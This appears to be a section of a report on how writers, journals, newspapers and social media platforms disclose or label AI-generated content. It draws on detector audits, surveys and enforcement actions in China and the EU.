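*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 17,059 of them (9.1%), classifying 57% of these as AI-generated and 43% as mixed. The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed any use of AI.

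False positives probably account for few of the flags. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot. At that rate across all the articles checked, about 190 of the 17,059 flags would be mistakes. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but independent tests have also found low false-positive rates. The choice of detector matters more. GPTZero classified as human about a fifth of a sample of articles that Pangram had labeled as AI. If GPTZero was right, AI had a part in about 7% of articles instead of 9%.

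Detectors can't tell what the AI did in a mixed article, and AI may have only lightly edited some of these articles. If the 200 articles had the same mix as all the flagged ones, about 115 were AI-generated. Even if none of the others needed a disclosure and all seven disclosures came from those 115, 94% of the AI-generated articles would have had no disclosure.

Few of these newspapers had promised to tell readers about their use of AI. Of the 200, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 allowed its use and two banned it. The missing disclosures therefore show how newspapers act when they have made no commitment, but not how many would break a rule.

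Under the EU's rules, many of these articles would need a label only if nobody had properly reviewed them. The researchers checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles for invented or false claims, such as fabricated quotes and wrong dates. Of these, 41 AI articles and five human ones contained at least one. The European Commission's minimum for review is a fact check, which should have caught many of these errors. A good share of the AI articles therefore probably would not have qualified for the human-review exception.

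AI use was much more common in small newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% in larger ones. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish. Machine translation does not seem to explain that high rate, because Pangram became less likely to flag a sample of articles after the researchers translated them.

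Some publishers disclose AI help where readers are unlikely to mind it. Advance Publications, the owner of several large regional papers, discloses AI use in its weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of them. By contrast, the researchers found AI-generated answers in *Dear Annie*, a popular advice column. Advice to a worried reader is much closer to the personal messages for which disclosure most reduces trust in the sender.

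Newspapers may not know whether guest writers used AI. In summer 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* for AI use, compared with 0.7% of those papers' news articles. Politicians, executives and scientists wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces, while veteran columnists hardly used AI. The researchers suggest asking contributors to declare their AI use when they submit an article. Declarations would still miss some AI text. Pangram classified one article as human-written but a source's quotation in it as AI-written, and the reporter may well not have known.

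### Journals that require disclosure

Scientific journals are a better test of compliance because most have a disclosure rule. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 (70%) required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. The study then searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that AI had helped with the writing, and found them in 76 (0.1%).

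Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. Authors were apparently no more likely to disclose AI use when a journal asked them to, but the comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others.

AI-written text spread equally fast in journals with and without AI policies. He and Bu take this as evidence that the policies failed to restrain AI use. But 96.8% of the journals that required disclosure explicitly allowed AI help with writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect their authors to use it less.

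The 0.1% figure understates how often authors now disclose AI use, because it includes the months just after ChatGPT appeared. In early 2023, 0.01% of papers carried a disclosure, but two years later 0.43% did. He and Bu estimate that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers involved AI.

He and Bu's search may also have missed some disclosures because it covered only the methods and acknowledgements. Many journals ask for a statement just before the references, and a few ask for it in the cover letter or submission form. Even if the search missed nine out of ten disclosures, the true rate in early 2025 would have been 4.3%, or a quarter of the papers with signs of AI writing.

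Another possibility is that many authors who disclosed nothing were following their journal's rules. Springer Nature journals, for example, don't require a scientist to declare that a chatbot corrected her English. He and Bu acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such polishing from drafting. Their study is strong evidence that readers rarely learn about AI help from the papers, but it can't show how many authors broke a rule.

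*AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites a review of more than 2,000 articles on medical education, 2.5% of which disclosed AI use. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 81% of 816 researchers said they used AI in some part of their work.

He and Bu suggest that authors are being cautious while the norms remain unsettled. Alex Glynn, who collects suspected cases of undisclosed AI use in journals, rejects this in The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*: "I would describe it as a lie". He wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary. Glynn's charge is fair when an author has a chatbot draft a section and ignores a clear instruction to disclose it, but not when the journal exempts what the author did. His proposal would make violations easier to identify, but it would also require many authors to declare minor help.

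### Stock statements at conferences

Disclosure is far more common in computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* reports disclosure statements in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language technology. The researchers used a language model to find the statements.

These papers are more recent than most of He and Bu's, and computer scientists are relatively open about using AI. The conferences also gave authors an obvious place to disclose it. ICLR encouraged a separate section in the paper, and EMNLP authors could answer a question on the submission checklist. Reviewers at ICLR don't see authors' names, which may make disclosure feel less risky.

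Most authors disclosed only minor help. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned code, but only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. The researchers also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI help with 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, while editing for readability scored near the bottom. The statements alone don't show whether authors use AI for editing much more often than for anything else or prefer to mention the uses people are less likely to object to.

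The statement that appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions followed this pattern. It said that a language model had helped polish the writing but had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, and that the authors took full responsibility. The papers had no authors in common, though the researchers first suspected that they did. Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated, so a chatbot may have written it.

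Exact copies of this statement made up less than 1% of the ICLR disclosures. It may have been true of every paper that carried it, since many authors use AI only for polishing, but readers can't tell whether authors chose the wording because it was accurate or convenient.

Authors and readers also disagree about what a statement should include. Among the computer scientists surveyed, 71% wanted authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed things that AI had not done, the detail that respondents wanted least. Authors have reason to volunteer this information, since it reassures reviewers that the ideas are the authors' own.

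A form that asks specific questions can produce better disclosure statements. The DAISY tool asks authors about their AI use and drafts a statement from the answers. When 31 academic authors tried it, the statements were on average 127 characters longer than those they wrote unaided and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. The authors felt no less comfortable about disclosing. However, nobody checked whether the answers were true, and authors can still hide their AI use when filling in a form.

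### What readers and writers say they want

Surveys find broad support for disclosure. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) cites a Trusting News survey of more than 6,000 people in which 93.8% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans considered it important to know whether AI had generated what they were reading. In another Pew survey, 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. Many readers seem to want information that would lower their confidence in the text, which gives writers a reason to withhold it.

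Saying yes to a general question about openness is easy, so answers about particular cases are more useful. Fang and colleagues described situations to 727 people, some from the reader's side and some from the writer's, and asked whether the writer needed to disclose AI use. Some of the texts were meant to be evaluated, such as cover letters, and others to teach or entertain.

Readers considered disclosure more necessary than writers did. Both groups were more likely to want it when AI had contributed something the writer couldn't have produced alone and when much of the AI's text went directly into the final version. The purpose of the text made no significant difference overall, although how much senders lose by disclosing AI use varies a good deal between kinds of message. The writer's effort made no significant difference either, which suggests that people don't want disclosure mainly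 to catch lazy writers.

Readers and writers disagreed most about cases where the writer let the AI take the lead, which made readers more likely to think disclosure necessary and writers less likely. A job applicant who asks a chatbot for "a good cover letter" and accepts the result may therefore feel less need to mention it than one who directed every paragraph, although an employer would have more interest in knowing. A rule that lets writers decide when to disclose AI use will tend to fail in the cases readers care about most.

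The computer scientists' answers give some support to the EU's human-review exception. On the five-point scale, they rated disclosure 0.44 points less necessary when the author did most of the work and closely checked the AI's output, and 0.49 points more necessary when the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely. So checking reduced the perceived need for disclosure but didn't remove it. The survey also combined checking with the author's share of the work, so it can't show whether checking alone is enough, as the EU assumes. And computer scientists who use chatbots every day may not share the views of a newspaper's readers.

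### Why writers keep quiet

Researchers most often say they don't disclose AI use because they fear being judged. Authors worry that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality or competence, and the experiments on trust suggest they have reason to. Some also feel guilty about using AI and are embarrassed to admit it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* adds that disclosing AI translation may reveal that English is not a scientist's first language, and suggests hiding such disclosures from reviewers until they have reached a decision.

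Other writers don't think they have anything to disclose. In a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and others, cited in the same paper, reasons for not disclosing AI use included believing that their own use was appropriate and feeling that AI use had become normal. Unclear rules make it easier to reach this conclusion. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had a disclosure policy, and the main professional societies give little detail in their policies about what a disclosure statement should contain.

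Writers also seem less likely to credit an AI than a human collaborator. Fang and colleagues describe research by Draxler and others that found this pattern, called the "AI ghostwriter effect". A chatbot can't ask for credit or feel slighted, so a writer who would always name a colleague may not think to mention the chatbot.

Some writers forget which parts of a text came from AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* describes an experiment by Zindulka and others in which people developed ideas and wrote texts alone, with AI, or with a mix of the two. A week later, they often misremembered which parts were theirs, and those who had mixed their own work with the AI's made the most errors. An honest author who fills in a journal's disclosure form months after drafting her paper could easily understate the AI's share.

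The remedy for nondisclosure depends on the reason for it. Heavier penalties might persuade a frightened author, but they can't help one who has forgotten what the chatbot wrote and needs a record, such as a saved chat history. An author who thinks her AI use is too trivial to mention needs a rule with examples. He and Bu's explanations are conjecture, and the surveys and experiments cover mostly academics and students. It is therefore unclear which reason is most common among people who write notices, newsletters or work emails.

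### Labels on social media

Social media platforms have tried to detect AI content themselves instead of relying on users to disclose it. Meta began doing this on a large scale in May 2024, when it added the label "Made with AI" to pictures whose metadata indicated the use of AI. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched. Editing software such as Photoshop records the use of some AI tools in a picture's metadata, and Meta applied the same label whether the tool had removed a speck of dust or generated the whole scene.

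In July 2024, Meta changed the label to "AI info", which users could tap for an explanation, and acknowledged that the old wording had not matched people's expectations. That September, it moved the label into a menu on content that people had only edited with AI, but kept it visible on AI-generated content.

The photographers had the same problem as writers whose own text a detector flags after light AI editing. A mark can show that an AI tool was used on a file but not how much the tool changed. Meta first made its label vaguer, much like the EU's basic "AI" icon, and then showed less of the label when the AI had done less. The second change makes sense only if the software can tell editing from generation. Metadata can sometimes record the difference for images, but free-form text has no metadata.

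Platforms still fail to label much of the AI content they promise to label. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted AI images and videos on five platforms. Its article *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that the platforms correctly labeled only 169 of the 516 posts, about a third. Its follow-up article, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, reports that Indicator repeated the test in early 2026 with more than 200 images and videos.

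| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test. The results depended heavily on the tool that made the file. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta marked them differently.

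The percentages depend on which tools Indicator chose. They are probably too high for posts by people who want to deceive, since those people can choose a tool that leaves no mark. The tests didn't cover written posts.

Platforms' own figures are hard to interpret. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, but nobody knows how many it should have labelled. The same trade site reports that Meta made disclosure compulsory for AI content in advertisements on Facebook and Instagram from 1 June 2026, and that undisclosed AI soon became one of the main reasons it rejected advertisements. Because Meta scans advertisements and a rejected one earns the advertiser nothing, advertisers have a much stronger reason to disclose than people who post personal photos do.

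Some AI labels are still voluntary. Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* reports on one for accounts that often share AI content. If Wu and colleagues' model of creators is right, the label will appeal mainly to artists whose followers already like AI work, so viewers will learn little about other accounts from its absence.

### Enforcement in China

China has enforced its labelling rules more visibly than any other country. In February 2026, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that platforms had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action China had disclosed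 since the rules took effect in September 2025.

Besides missing labels, the violations TechNode mentions include made-up stories, false incidents and the impersonation of public figures. Later campaigns had a similar emphasis. *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times* (证券时报), covers the first phase of a wider campaign against AI misuse, which began in April 2026. The campaign's targets included missing labels, unregistered AI models and weak safety filters, and regulators took action against 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products. The newspaper also describes the arrest of someone surnamed Luo for using AI to invent and spread a story that the founder of a drinks company wouldn't drink its products, an offence that a label would hardly have excused.

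Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September the second phase had led to the removal of 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts. The regulator's notice, reproduced in 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), lists examples including fake disaster scenes, face-swapped celebrities and violent cartoons aimed at children. The example closest to AI-assisted writing was a group of accounts promoting software that posed as real people and posted masses of near-identical comments. In November, the regulator reported action against another 3,961 accounts for using AI to impersonate public figures, according to 每日经济新闻's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题 处置账号3961个* (2026).

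None of these notices describes a penalty for an accurate text that only lacked an AI label. Someone in China who posts a correct health notice drafted by a chatbot without declaring it has probably broken the rules but seems unlikely to face a serious penalty.

Short videos are the exception, because platforms check them specifically for missing labels. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) reports that over about a month, six platforms removed 37,000 videos, suspended 3,400 accounts and added labels to more than 600,000 videos. The rules for these videos cover staged scenes as well as AI. *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), from China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, describes a further campaign that led platforms to remove 241,000 videos and correct or add labels 1.275 million times in about two months. The examples it names are all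 staged scenes, such as actors posing as a single father who delivers food with his child.

Platforms added or corrected about 16 labels for every video they removed in the first campaign, and about 5 in the second. This helps viewers but hardly deters creators. If the only consequence of getting caught is the label that a creator should have added anyway, she loses nothing by leaving it off and hoping that nobody notices. In terms of the earlier condition, the penalty P equals the cost of disclosure C, so C < d × P can never hold.

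### Enforcement in the EU

No fine or formal case under Article 50 was publicly known by early December 2026. The labelling duty was then only four months old, and the grace period for older AI systems to start marking their output had just ended, so the lack of known cases does little to show whether companies are complying.

National authorities, which handle most enforcement, have been slow to prepare. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. Brinsa (2026), a commentator on AI governance, notes in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that the European Artificial Intelligence Board had enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties on its agenda on 17 September. Brinsa takes this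 as a sign of a regulator at work, but discussing priorities is a much earlier step than opening cases.

Companies that sign the code of practice promise to follow it, but a signature is not evidence that they do. OpenAI, for example, has signed the code. In August, Yicai reported that the company was using signed metadata and a watermark for some of its output, recently including audio, and described marking text as a future step. Chatbot text matters most for AI-assisted writing, so whether large providers now watermark it will be an early test of the code.

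There also appears to be no published audit of how often EU publishers label the texts that Article 50 covers. An outside audit would be hard, because the auditor couldn't tell whether an editor had reviewed an unlabelled AI article.

### Comparison with advertising and ghostwriting

The figures for AI look much like those for influencers, at least where writers have no prompt to disclose.

| Record | Share with no disclosure | Share of what |
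|---|---|---|
| Paid posts on Twitter, 2014–21 | 96% | Estimated advertisements |
| American newspapers, 2025 | 96.5% | Articles that Pangram flagged |
| Journal papers, early 2025 | About 97.5% | Papers with estimated AI writing |
| Medical writers, 2008 | 42% | Contributions the writers reported |
| EMNLP papers, 2025 | 60% | All papers |
| ICLR papers, 2026 | 36% | All submissions |

The last two rows include authors who didn't use AI, so the non-disclosure rates among those who did must be lower than 60% and 36%. The newspaper and journal rates could also be too high because a journalist or scientist who used AI may have nothing to disclose, whereas an influencer who was paid for a post always has something to disclose. Some of the non-disclosure in the AI records is therefore legitimate, but almost none of the non-disclosure in the advertising record is.

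Authors apparently disclose AI use at much the same rate whether or not the journal requires it. Similarly, journals that made authors list their individual contributions had about as many ghost authors as journals that didn't. In both cases, journals did little to check what authors reported. When NeurIPS began screening papers with the AI detector Pangram, it could reject them without review, but a detector's flag is weaker evidence than the invoices and drafts that revealed Wyeth's use of ghostwriters.

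German influencers and ICLR authors both disclosed more than others, but for different reasons. In Germany, authorities and courts imposed fines. At ICLR, enforcement was not strict, but authors had a section ready for the statement and could admit to AI use that hardly anyone minds. An easy form may be enough to get people to report harmless help, but the ghostwriting record suggests it would do little to reveal help that an author has a strong reason to hide.

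Audits of published text can't measure undisclosed AI contributions well, because they depend on detectors, which miss some AI writing and can't show what the writer asked for. The lawsuits over hormone treatments produced internal documents that showed who had written what. A comparable study of AI would need writers to share their chat histories, so researchers could compare the chatbot's contribution with what the published text disclosed. Volunteers would probably be more honest than other writers, so the result would be a minimum estimate of non-disclosure.
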